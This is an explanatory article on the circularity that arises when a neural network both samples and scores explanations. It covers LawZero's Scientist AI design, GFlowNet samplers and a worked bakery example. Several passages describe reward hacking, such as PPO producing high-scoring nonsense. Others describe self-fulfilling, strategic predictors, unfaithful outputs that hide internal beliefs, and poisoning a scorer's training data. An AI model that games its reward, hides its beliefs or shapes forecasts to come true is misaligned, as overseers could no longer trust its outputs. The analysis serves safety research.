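# Circularity when neural networks both score and sample explanations

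## Networks that write explanations and networks that weigh them

Bayesian inference is a method for working out how strongly observations support each of several rival explanations. It requires two numbers for each explanation. The prior is the explanation's probability before considering the observations. The likelihood is the probability of the observations if the explanation is true. Multiplying the two for each explanation, then scaling the products so they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the explanation's probability given the observations.

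Some AI designs use neural networks to apply this method to questions in ordinary language, where the explanations are sentences and there is no table of priors and likelihoods to consult. One network, the sampler, writes candidate explanations. Another, the scorer, computes the prior, the likelihood or both. The scorer is usually a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words. Designers hope the posterior will be more accurate than the language model's unaided answers, but the numbers used to calculate it come from that same model.

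### Six failed batches

A bakery makes 20 batches of bread, and 6 fail. The owner considers two explanations. Explanation A is a faulty thermostat, which would make 30% of batches fail. Explanation B is old yeast, which would make 20% fail. Suppose that exactly one explanation is true, that batches fail independently, and that the owner has no reason to favor either explanation in advance.

There are 38,760 ways to pick which 6 batches out of 20 fail. Under A each of these patterns has probability 0.3⁶ × 0.7¹⁴, which makes the likelihood of six failures about 0.192. Under B the same calculation, with 0.2⁶ × 0.8¹⁴, gives about 0.109. Bayes' rule then reads:

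P(A | data) = P(A) × P(data | A) / (P(A) × P(data | A) + P(B) × P(data | B))

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty thermostat | 0.50 | 0.192 | 0.096 | 0.64 |
| B: old yeast | 0.50 | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.36 |

The observed failure rate is exactly what A predicts, but B still has more than a third of the probability because 20 batches is a small sample. The prior also matters. If an engineer serviced the thermostat last month and the owner therefore gives A a prior of 0.25, the posterior for A is 0.37 on the same evidence, and the yeast becomes the more probable explanation.

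The posterior also covers only the listed explanations. If we add damp flour, which would make 35% of batches fail, and give all three explanations equal priors, the probability of the thermostat explanation drops from 0.64 to 0.41, even though we have no new evidence about the oven or the bread.

### Where the circle closes

In a real bakery, the 30% could come from a log of past batches baked with faulty thermostats, and anyone who doubts the 0.64 can check the log. Without the log, a language model could instead output a prior for thermostat trouble and a likelihood for six failures in 20, and the calculation would be the same.

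Suppose the network's likelihood for A is too low by a factor of 2.7, so that it outputs 0.071 instead of 0.192. This is an error of one nat, the unit of natural log probability. The posterior for A falls to 0.39, and the owner throws out good yeast. Bayes' rule does not detect the mistake. It makes the final probabilities coherent with the inputs, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability, but coherent probabilities can all be wrong. The 0.39 is the scorer's posterior, which is the probability that follows from the scorer's own numbers, whether or not they are right.

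The scoring is not completely circular. The six failures are a real count, and the language model learned its numbers from text that people wrote about real ovens, so the scorer's posterior may well be good. But the count can affect the choice between thermostat and yeast only through the scorer's likelihoods, and asking the same network to review the result relies on the same source again. Correcting an error in the posterior requires an external anchor, a source of correction whose output the scorer does not compute, such as a thermometer in the oven.

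How tight the circle is depends on how the designers connect the two jobs, and there are three degrees of it.

In the loosest arrangement, engineers fix the scorer's weights and train a separate network, the sampler, to write explanations in proportion to their scores. This is a form of amortized inference, in which most of the search computation happens during training and the trained network then produces posterior samples directly. The scorer shapes the sampler but is not changed by it, so the scorer's one-nat error about the thermostat stays the same however long the sampler trains, though the sampler can add errors of its own. An outside test of the scorer's numbers also stays valid until the engineers change its weights.

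When one network both writes and scores explanations, it tends to underrate the same explanations it fails to write. A network whose training text mentioned few faulty thermostats will seldom write explanation A, and it may well give A a low score on the rare occasions when A comes up. A separate sampler might at least have proposed A. Sharing weights also means that training the network to write better explanations can change how it scores them.

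Circularity is strongest when developers retrain the scorer on the sampler's output. Suppose the scorer is exactly right at first. The sampler writes 100 explanations, 64 of which name the thermostat as the cause, and the developers retrain the scorer on all 100 until its prior for A is 0.64. Applying Bayes' rule to the same six failures now gives A a probability of 0.76, although there is no new evidence. Tests done before the retraining can't be assumed to hold for the retrained scorer.

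### The Scientist AI design

The leading case is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. The system is meant to predict without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides it into a world model, which generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions by approximating an average over those theories.

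In that version, the prior need not come from a language model. It falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down a theory, so ten extra bits lower it by a factor of about a thousand. That version does not specify a language for the theories, and the choice affects their lengths.

The likelihood is harder to compute because a theory covers only some aspects of the world. The thermostat explanation leaves out the weather, the flour and the person on shift, and an exact likelihood would require summing over everything left out. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow that, in practice, the inference machine may itself estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. Elsewhere in the paper, they propose training the inference machine partly on synthetic data generated from the world model's theories. Together, these steps form a tight loop in which the theories help train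 the inference machine, and its likelihoods help determine which theories the world model favors. Training can also include real data, and how much error they correct depends on how well they cover the question at hand.

The 2025 paper already describes one systematic error in such a loop. The inference machine will tend to underestimate the likelihood of the data under theories that take a lot of computation to apply. The paper presents this as useful. For large molecules, it would lead the system to prefer a chemist's approximations to the equations of quantum physics, which the system could not work through. That is reasonable if the aim is a usable theory. But if the aim is to learn which explanation is true, a true explanation can be rejected because the network cannot compute its implications.

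Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a later version in three stages.

The first step, called contextualization, prepares the training data. It marks direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven results as facts, and turns nearly everything else into a communication act, a record that a particular source said a particular thing. The six failed batches would be recorded as a fact. The baker's remark that the thermostat is fine would be recorded as the fact that the baker said so on Tuesday, and "the thermostat is fine" would become an unobserved statement for the system to assess. This is meant to keep the system from accepting a claim as true merely because many people repeat it.

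The Predictor then learns from these records. It takes a statement, with some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, for which the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model instead assigns probabilities to the next piece of text.

At deployment, a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. The Predictor estimates that risk as well.

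For harder questions, the Predictor works with an Explainer, a network that proposes unobserved statements worth considering. Suppose the question is whether tomorrow's first batch will fail. The Predictor can estimate the probability directly, or the Explainer can first propose "the thermostat is faulty". The Predictor then gives a probability for that statement (0.64), a probability of failure if it is true (0.30) and a probability of failure if it is false (0.20, if old yeast is the only alternative). The weighted average is 0.26. The extra step may well improve the answer because it makes the system consider possible causes, but all three probabilities come from the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues state explicitly that the Explainer is "not an independent source of truth".

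Training has the same structure. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the statements that the Explainer proposes, and these produce gradients, the signals that adjust the Predictor's weights. So the Predictor learns in part from statements whose truth values it supplied itself. The recorded observations also constrain what it learns. If the Predictor assigns a low probability to a faulty thermostat, and six failures are hard to account for otherwise, the training objective should penalize that low probability. But the Predictor also estimates how hard the failures are to account for.

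The circularity arises in the computation, not in the mathematics of the 2026 paper. In the mathematics, the prior and a fixed dataset define the target posterior without reference to the Predictor, and the training objective must have that posterior as its only minimum. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior for realistic questions, so nobody can directly measure how far the Predictor is from it, and a working system has to use learned estimates in place of the exact likelihoods.

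*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview for general readers, defends dividing the work between a generator and an estimator by analogy with proof systems, in which a powerful but untrusted prover offers arguments and a limited but trustworthy verifier checks them. The paper allows the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the system can then evaluate them neutrally. The analogy assumes that the estimator is trustworthy, which is the question here. People trust a proof verifier because it applies a few fixed rules that they can inspect, but the estimator is a trained network whose reliability has to be shown. A verifier also checks only what the prover puts forward. If the generator never writes "the flour is damp", the estimator never weighs it, and the thermostat explanation stays at 0.64.

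### What LawZero has specified and what it has not built

The 2026 paper gives definitions, requirements and proofs, but no trained system. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, under stated assumptions. Bengio and colleagues state the requirements contextualization must meet but give no completed algorithm for it. They propose a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral", with description length as an example. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and they leave empirical validation to future work.

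Some parts already work on a smaller scale. The 2025 paper points to generative flow networks (GFlowNets), samplers trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a given reward. Researchers have used them to sample causal models in approximate proportion to their posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues add that this work has so far covered only single-domain theories short enough for a network far smaller than a frontier model to write out, and they regard scaling it up as an open problem.

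LawZero is now gathering the resources to try this. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. The Canadian and German governments have since backed the organization with C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

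Under the 2026 specification, the Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, so findings about such models as scorers apply only indirectly to Scientist AI. They are still relevant because Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a pre-trained model with their objective and data could provide evidence about the framework. The findings apply more directly to the simpler designs, in which an off-the-shelf language model supplies the scores.

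### Three meanings of "honest"

LawZero presents Scientist AI as honest, and the word covers three different properties.

An answer can be honest in the sense that it is calibrated to the world. The thermostat is then at fault in 64% of all the bakeries for which a system outputs 0.64. An answer can also be faithful to what the network internally represents, so that it does not hide or distort information the network holds. Or it can be unaffected by the effects it would have. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor with this last property disinterested.

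The scorer with the one-nat error outputs 0.39 for the thermostat. Suppose that nothing inside the network indicates a better figure, and that the owner's reaction did not influence the number. The answer is then faithful and disinterested but still badly calibrated.

A network can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose 100 bakeries have had six failures each, and 64 of the bakeries have a faulty thermostat. A network that outputs 0.64 for every bakery is perfectly calibrated on this group. But if it also received photographs of the ovens, and its internal activations separate the 64 faulty thermostats from the 36 sound ones, then its answers leave out most of what it represents. Checking the 0.64 outputs against the number of faulty thermostats would not reveal this.

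A predictor can also be accurate because its forecasts influence what happens. For example, if a system forecasts that tomorrow's bread will fail and the baker throws the dough away in response, the forecast comes true. If training rewards forecasts for coming true after people have acted on them, it can favor outputs that cause their own fulfillment. Such a predictor has an excellent record but is not disinterested. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then deliberately loses the game.

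The 2026 paper defines "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", and adds that an honest system can be wrong. Its standard of comparison is the Bayesian posterior, which may itself be mistaken if there are too few data or the prior is bad. The definition therefore secures disinterest most firmly, because the prior, the model class and the data determine the answer, without any preference about its effects. Calibration to the world depends on how good those inputs are.

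Faithfulness is the least settled of the three. The design makes the system reason through explicit statements in natural language, which people can read and question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the network could encode beliefs that never appear in those statements.

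## How errors in the score reach the sampled explanations

The effect of a wrong score is easiest to follow in the loosest arrangement, where a separate sampler learns from a fixed scorer. Designers need a sampler because a language model could write too many explanations to list. The bakery owner had two explanations and could add up the products by hand. If every English sentence of up to 20 words is a candidate, a network can quickly score any single sentence, but nobody can compute the sum over all of them.

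### Training a sampler to match the scores

A GFlowNet builds an explanation in steps. For text, each step adds one token (a word or piece of a word) until the network outputs a stop symbol. The probability that the sampler writes a whole explanation z is q(z), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each finished explanation has a reward, and both of its factors come from the scorer:

R(z) = P(z) × P(data | z)

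Training aims at a balance condition, which comes in several versions. Tristan Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), describes trajectory balance as the most popular. For text it reads:

T × q(z) = R(z)

T is a single positive number learned during training, along with the sampler. The general condition has one more factor, because a program can assemble an object such as a molecule in many different orders. A sentence written from left to right can be assembled in only one order, so that factor equals one.

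The training loop has four steps:

1. The sampler, or a more exploratory variant of it, writes a batch of explanations.
2. The scorer computes R(z) for each one.
3. The training program computes the loss for each one, (log T + log q(z) − log R(z))².
4. Gradient descent adjusts the sampler's weights and T to shrink the loss, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the bakery sampler initially writes "faulty thermostat" 20% of the time and "old yeast" 80% of the time, with T at 0.15. For the thermostat, T × q is 0.03 and the reward is 0.096, so the sampler writes it about a third as often as it should. For the yeast, T × q is 0.12 and the reward is 0.055, so the sampler writes it about twice as often as it should. The losses are 1.35 for the thermostat and 0.61 for the yeast. Training raises the thermostat's probability to 64% and lowers the yeast's to 36%, where both losses are zero.

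If the loss is zero for every explanation z, then q(z) = R(z) / T. The probabilities must add up to one, so T equals the sum of all the rewards. Dividing prior times likelihood by that sum is Bayes' rule, so the sampler reproduces the scorer's posterior exactly. Deleu also proves that a solution exists for any non-negative reward, whether or not the reward is correct. With the erroneous likelihood of 0.071, a perfectly trained sampler writes the thermostat explanation 39% of the time.

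Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022), in a tutorial on the method, note that this reward is internal, unlike the external reward of ordinary reinforcement learning. The training program can query it as often as the computing budget allows, so they worry much more about underfitting than overfitting. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, give the same reason for separating a compact world model from a very large inference network, which can train on unlimited internal queries. These queries help train the sampler, but if the scorer is fixed, they add no information about the things being explained.

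How much errors in the score matter depends on what computes the reward. One of Deleu's examples is a sampler for decision trees, which are simple flowcharts that classify data. A closed formula gives the likelihood directly from recorded data, and anyone can check it, but there is no such formula for a language model's score.

### A language model that scores its own reasoning

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) is an early demonstration of using a language model as the scorer. Its accuracy figures are dated because the models had at most 6 billion parameters, but its setup is still the clearest example of one network supplying the whole reward.

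Each training example has a question and a known answer, and the sampler writes the hidden reasoning that connects them. A fixed language model computes the probability of the question, reasoning and answer as one text. For a given question, this probability is proportional to the prior of the reasoning times the likelihood of the answer. The sampler starts as a copy of this model, and the balance loss then tunes it.

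In a warm-up task where the correct target was known, the model had to write random integers up to 100, each equally often. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution (the average gap in log probability) fell from 3.37 nats to about 0.0001. The sampler's own error nearly vanished when the score was correct and the set of outputs was small.

The other tasks used the language model's score:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | GFlowNet sampler | Another baseline |
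|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story's missing sentence (coherence out of 5, rated by GPT-4) | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 (prompting) |
| Tell opinion from fact in film reviews, 10 labeled examples | 64.3% | 71.4% | 61.3% (prompting) |
| The same, 50 labeled examples | 89.7% | 87.7% | 65.8% (prompting) |
| Arithmetic with 3 numbers | 72.1% | 95.2% | 30.6% (PPO) |
| Arithmetic with 4 numbers | 19.6% | 75.4% | 13.7% (PPO) |
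| Arithmetic with 5 numbers, more than in training | 12.8% | 40.7% | 5.6% (PPO) |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a model to maximize its reward. In the arithmetic task, the models had a calculator that could evaluate two numbers at a time. Training with PPO produced strings that scored well but made no sense, mostly copies of the problem that never called the calculator. In three examples printed by Hu and colleagues, the fixed model scored the nonsense 6.8, 9.3 and 14.6 nats higher than correct reasoning for the same problem.

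The smallest gap between the nonsense and the correct reasoning in their printed scores is 6.8 nats. Even at that gap, a sampler with zero loss would write the nonsense about 870 times as often. The trained sampler usually reached the right answer, so it cannot have matched the scorer's posterior over all strings. This suggests that its better results have a different explanation from the one they give, which is that matching the whole distribution makes the sampler robust to a faulty reward.

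The training probably succeeded because it had outside help. Hu and colleagues loaded 50 correct demonstrations into the replay buffer, a store of examples that training revisits. Without them, accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95.2% to 22.6%, which is below PPO's. They attribute the fall to how hard it is to find good reasoning unaided. They also put three worked examples before each problem when computing the score, which improved the scorer somewhat. For the story task, none of the base models gave plausible stories a high probability, so they first trained the scorer on the full set of training stories.

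The film reviews show a subtler problem. For reviews that expressed an opinion, the sampler's two most common reasons were that the review was "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience". Together they made up 52% of its output. Neither is a reason to call a review subjective, but both presumably led the scorer to give the correct label a higher probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so hallucination and miscalibration remain.

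### Where newer samplers get their scores

Later work applies the method to larger models and harder tasks, using scores that depend on the network to very different degrees. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the starting model's probability of a solution as the prior and replaces the likelihood with a check against the known answer, which does not depend on the network. On math benchmarks, matching this score beat two reward-maximizing methods, GRPO by 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% on average, and produced more varied solutions. The target is only loosely a posterior, though, because *FlowRL* treats the weight of the answer check as a training setting rather than estimating it as a likelihood.

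In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simplified the method by removing the separate network that estimates T. Their 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists other uses, including puzzle reasoning and searching for prompts that make a language model misbehave.

*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped the answer check. Its score is the base model's own probability of a solution, raised to the fourth power to favour likely solutions over unlikely ones, with a penalty for answers in the wrong format. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 24.95% to 42.17% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 42.38% for GRPO with answer labels. So training a model almost entirely on its own scores can produce much better answers, provided it already tends to give correct solutions a high probability. Sampling likely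 tokens more often, without any training, gave 35.93%, almost two thirds of the gain.

The log probability of a text falls roughly in proportion to its length, so a score built from it favors short answers. When Chen and colleagues trained on the raw score in the same experiments, the model inherited this bias and its responses became very short, both with the balance loss and with reinforcement learning. Averaging the score over tokens worked until the model learned to repeat meaningless tokens. The final version corrects for length within the loss, which the researchers could do because they had seen what was wrong with the score.

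Sampling explanations in proportion to their scores still produces some lower-scoring ones, but it did not prevent the collapse in *PowerFlow*, because short answers had the highest scores. The collapse is relevant to *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025), which trains a sampler to write hidden reasoning about images and claims that estimating the posterior inherently prevents reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward.

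### How far an error of a few nats spreads

Let R*(z) be the score that a correct prior and likelihood would give, and let e(z) be the scorer's error in nats:

log R(z) = log R*(z) + e(z)

For a fully trained sampler, the odds between two explanations are then:

q(z₁) / q(z₂) = R*(z₁) / R*(z₂) × exp(e(z₁) − e(z₂))

In the bakery example, the correct odds of the thermostat explanation to the yeast explanation are 1.76. If the scorer underrates the thermostat explanation by one nat, the odds are multiplied by 0.37 and fall to 0.65, so the sampler writes that explanation 39% of the time. If the scorer underrates both explanations by one nat, the errors cancel and the sampler still writes the thermostat explanation 64% of the time. The error e(z) combines the errors in the prior and the likelihood, and the likelihood's part can grow with more observations.

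Random errors do not cancel in the same way when one good explanation competes with a large number of poor ones. Consider two poor explanations with equal correct scores, one overrated by 2 nats and the other underrated by 2. The first gets 7.4 times its correct weight and the second 0.14 times. The average is 3.8, so the pair gains weight even though its errors average zero. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the expected multiplier is:

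E[exp(e)] = exp(s² / 2)

At s = 2 nats this is again about 7.4. Suppose a good explanation should have 90% of the posterior and its score is exact, while 1,000 poor explanations should share the other 10% equally. The sampler will then produce one of the poor explanations about 45% of the time.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Multiplier for the poor class | Share of samples (correct share 10%) | Average overrating of a sampled poor explanation | Overrating of the best-scoring of 1,000 |
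|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1.13 | 11% | 0.25 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 1 nat | 1.65 | 15% | 1 nat | 3.2 nats |
| 2 nats | 7.4 | 45% | about 4 nats | 6.5 nats |

The fourth column follows from the sampler writing overrated explanations more often. The explanations people see therefore have an average error of about s², although the average over the whole class is zero. The last column applies to a system that scores all 1,000 poor explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so at s = 2 the system overrates the explanation it keeps by about 6.5 nats, a factor of roughly 650.

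These figures assume independent errors, but a language model probably makes similar errors on similar explanations. If a scorer overrates every explanation that mentions thermostats by 2 nats, their probabilities relative to each other don't change, but each becomes 7.4 times as probable relative to the other explanations. Adding more thermostat explanations doesn't reduce this factor. The normal distribution may also understate how often large errors occur. With s = 2, it would make a gap of 14.6 nats in favor of nonsense very unlikely, yet the arithmetic task produced one.

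### Sampling in proportion or picking the maximum

Picking the best-scoring candidate selects for overrating more strongly than sampling does, and a wider search makes this worse. At s = 2, the best of a million equally poor candidates is overrated by about 9.7 nats, while the overrating of a sampled one stays near 4. The maximum can still be the better choice. In the example with 1,000 poor explanations, the good explanation leads each of them by 9.1 nats. An overrating of 6.5 nats does not close that gap, so the maximum is almost certainly the good explanation. Sampling produces a poor one nearly half the time because the small weights of the many poor explanations add up.

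Sampling has an advantage over taking the maximum when a few explanations are close and the errors are modest. If the score underrates the thermostat explanation by one nat, taking the maximum always returns the yeast, and the owner never hears of the thermostat. Sampling still produces the thermostat explanation 39% of the time, which is enough to prompt someone to put a thermometer in the oven. When the error is as large as in the arithmetic task, the two methods barely differ. If the only candidates are the nonsense and the correct reasoning, a gap of 6.8 nats gives the nonsense 99.9% of the samples.

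Between these two methods is a continuous range, in which a sampler draws explanations in proportion to R(z) raised to a power α. At α = 1 it samples in proportion to the score itself, and as α grows its output approaches the maximum. The power multiplies errors in the log score along with real differences, so at α = 4 an error of one nat changes the odds by a factor of 55 instead of 2.7. Raising α therefore helps where the scorer mostly ranks explanations correctly, as it seems to have done on the math benchmarks, and does harm where the ranking is wrong.

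Reinforcement learning can fall anywhere in this range. It often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Chen and colleagues note that the best policy under such a penalty is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward / β). If the starting model is the prior, the reward is the log likelihood and β is 1, this policy is exactly the posterior. Reducing β towards zero turns training into a search for the maximum likelihood. So the strength of the penalty matters more here than whether engineers call the method reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference.

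### Explanations the sampler never writes

The sampler can also be wrong even when the score is correct. When damp flour is a third candidate, the scorer's posterior for the thermostat is 0.41. But if the sampler never generates "damp flour" during training, the loss can fall to zero on the other two explanations while the sampler still gives the thermostat a probability of 0.64, so the training loss doesn't reveal the error.

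The zero-loss theorem therefore requires training to give every possible explanation some chance of appearing. Deleu notes that where this chance is zero, the mismatch can take any value while the loss remains at its minimum. The usual remedies are to pick a random next step now and then, to flatten the sampler's probabilities, and to replay explanations found earlier. Bengio likewise says in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference* that the method needs an exploratory training policy to discover separate regions of high probability. Exploration is hard in text because random tokens seldom form a sensible sentence. The drop to 22.6% in the arithmetic task shows how much can depend on supplying good examples at the start.

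Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, put a number on the problem. They measure the distance between the sampler and its target as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For trajectory balance, their result implies:

distance ≤ 2 × √(2 × C × L)

L is half the average squared mismatch on the training examples. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of any explanation's share of the disagreement between sampler and target to its share of the training examples. With a typical mismatch of 0.1 nats, L is 0.005, so the distance is at most 0.2 nats if C is 1 and at most 0.63 if C is 10. If an explanation on which the sampler and target disagree never appears in training, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

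Scientist AI has a partial safeguard against missed explanations. When a question involves someone's claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the truth of that claim among the statements it proposes. The rule does not cover explanations that nobody has mentioned, such as damp flour.

Engineers can detect the sampler's faults without knowing the truth about the oven. They can collect candidate explanations from another source, such as a slower search or a list written by bakers, and have the scorer rate them. If a candidate scores well but hardly ever appears in the samples, the sampler has missed it. More generally, if candidates appear too often or too rarely for their scores, training is incomplete. But if the sampler produces every explanation in proportion to its score and the thermostat still turns out to be sound far more often than predicted, the score is wrong,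 and only an external anchor can expose the error.

More computing power helps only with the sampler's faults. Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computation, because training comes closer to the single best solution of its objective. When a fixed network supplies the score, as it does here, that solution is the scorer's posterior, so further training can reduce accuracy. On the three printed arithmetic problems, a sampler closer to that posterior would have written more nonsense.

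### Deliberate manipulation of the scorer

The error formulas also apply to deliberate errors. A manipulator who raises one explanation's score by 3 nats multiplies its odds against each unaffected rival by about 20, and a well-trained sampler reproduces this change in full. Averages over random errors do not protect against this, because the manipulator chooses which explanation to favor.

One route is poisoned data, meaning text planted in the scorer's training set to change what it learns. A change limited to one topic could leave the scorer's average accuracy almost unchanged, so a general test might well miss it. The 2026 specification of Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that no adversary has selected the observations. Because most text is recorded as claims by named sources, the Predictor's estimate of each source's reliability is also a natural target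 for an attacker.

Persuasive wording can also distort the score, without changing the scorer's weights. A language model scores the exact words of an explanation, so a fluent or authoritative phrasing may score higher than a plain one with the same meaning. Such phrasing may come from a person who submits explanations or evidence. A sampler can also produce it without any intent to persuade, because training makes it write whatever scores well.

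Comparing the scores of several paraphrases can reveal part of the scoring error. If the errors due to wording are independent, averaging the log scores of four paraphrases halves their standard deviation. A drop from 2 nats to 1, for example, reduces the multiplier for a large class of poor explanations from 7.4 to 1.65. Averaging does not reduce an error due to meaning, such as one from a planted belief that thermostats of one brand never fail, because the error is the same in every paraphrase.

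## What a language model's probability of a hypothesis measures

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, but Bayes' rule requires a prior for the claim that the words express. Different wordings of the same claim can differ in probability by a factor of thousands, so wording can affect a hypothesis's score. Hu and colleagues, for instance, put string probabilities directly into their sampler's reward.

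### The probability of a sentence

A language model reads a prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole string is the product of these numbers:

P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "One problem at this bakery is that". It leaves out the six failed batches, because a prior must not depend on them. With invented token probabilities, the last one for the period, the scorer might give:

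- "the thermostat is faulty.": 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00006
- "the yeast is old.": 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00006
- "the oven's temperature regulator is malfunctioning.": 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.000000012

The two thermostat sentences make the same claim, but the short, common wording is 5,000 times as probable as the long, rare one, a gap of 8.5 nats. Both claims also have other wordings, such as "the thermostat is broken". Suppose that all wordings together add up to 0.00012 for the thermostat and 0.00008 for the yeast. The prior then depends on which strings the scorer compares:

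| Strings compared | Prior for the thermostat | Posterior after six failures |
|---|---|---|
| The short wording of each claim | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The long thermostat wording and the short yeast wording | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| All wordings of each claim | 0.60 | 0.72 |

A sampler that draws sentences in proportion to their scores automatically adds up the scores of each explanation's wordings. If every wording has the same likelihood, the sampler produces some wording of the thermostat explanation 72% of the time. Sampling directly from the language model has the same effect, as Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) do in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*. They only sample from their prior because they consider scoring it intractable. A system that scores only one sentence per explanation leaves out the probability of the other wordings.

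Even the summed figure of 0.60 measures only the thermostat's share of the sentences likely to follow the prompt, not the probability that the thermostat is faulty. That share depends on what people choose to write about. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention the color of a yellow one. Bakers may likewise write about faulty thermostats, which are a nuisance to fix, but throw out old yeast without mentioning it.

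Wagner and Abend describe a further gap that would remain even if every writer knew the true probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Someone trying to predict the next toss correctly should always say heads. A model that learned perfectly from such predictions would give "heads" a probability of 1, although the event's probability is 0.6.

### Length, word frequency and competing wordings

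String probability favors short texts, as the collapse to short answers in *PowerFlow* showed. A common correction, used in *Shades of Zero* (2025), averages the log probability over the tokens. The short thermostat sentence then scores −1.94 nats per token and the long one −2.28, which reduces the gap from 8.5 nats to about 0.3. But the averaged score is no longer a log probability. Dividing by the number of tokens is the same as raising the prior to a small power, so it also shrinks real differences between explanations, and the prior then has little effect next to a likelihood that has not been scaled down.

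Rare words also lower a sentence's score, though studies disagree about how much this matters. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues tested whether models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. Models did better when the word describing the possible event was common, and worse when the word describing the impossible event was common. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found no significant effect of word frequency in its sentence pairs, and an inconsistent effect of word length. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) warns that a sentence's probability can reflect naturalness, expected vocabulary and length as well as grammaticality.

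A language model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same claim, so each wording gets less. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". The model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is also right but isn't listed, so "Whirlpool bath" can get less probability than "Coffee cup", another listed option.

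They corrected for this by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of how passages continue. Averaging over tokens raised accuracy on that last test to 77.2%, but no single correction worked on every test.

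The division also cancels out the answer's own probability. By Bayes' rule, the resulting ratio measures how much the question and the answer support each other. It can help to pick an answer from a list, but it cannot supply the prior that a Bayesian scorer needs.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition cannot change which answer wins when the unlisted strings have less total probability than the gap between the two leading options. A multiple-choice test depends only on which answer wins, but Bayes' rule uses the probabilities themselves, so a scorer can rank the explanations correctly and still produce a wrong posterior.

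### Prompts and further training

Rewording a prompt can shift probability between phrases without adding any information. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. Under one prompt, "urgent review" gets a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" gets 0.15. Under an equivalent prompt, they get 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but both phrases indicate an urgent case, and the total probability of an urgent case is 0.60 under either prompt.

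Grouping phrases by meaning does not make the resulting probability a posterior. Dixon therefore fitted a correction on cases with known posteriors and tested it on new cases. With two small OpenAI models, the corrected probabilities were fairly close to the correct posteriors and mostly stayed stable under paraphrase, but they still changed with the order of the evidence. The correction relies on information from outside the language model, since the known posteriors came from a separate probability model.

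*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives an example of why a language model's raw probabilities need correcting. The model put nearly all its probability on state B, which two phrases in the prompt matched literally. The reference posterior, which combined all five pieces of evidence with the prior, favored state A.

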